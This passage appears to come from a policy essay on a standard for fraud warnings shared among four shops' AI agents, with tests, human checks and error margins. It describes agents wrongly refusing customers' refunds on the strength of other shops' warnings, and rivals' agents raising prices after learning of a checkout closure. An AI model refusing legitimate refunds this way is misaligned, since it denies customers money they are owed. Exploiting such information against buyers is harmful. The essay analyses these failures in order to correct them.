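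The shops could fix both problems without giving up the warnings. They could let any shop with a verified identity join, and they could have a person check a refund before an agent refuses it because of another shop's warning. The tester would then run the month again.

The standard should also cover the content of warnings. Suppose one agent writes in a warning that its shop will close its checkout from six until nine that evening to repair a fault. Rivals' agents might raise their prices for those three hours. The tester can replay the incident without the closing time. If the other shops defend themselves equally well and prices no longer rise, the standard should forbid closing times in warnings.

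Somebody must still choose the margin. If the human checks reduce the number of wrongly refused customers only to 46, the arrangement still fails under a 10 per cent margin, although it saves the shops 30,000 dollars a month. A committee might reasonably allow 15 per cent in exchange for less fraud, but the customers who lose their refunds should have a say, not just the four shops.
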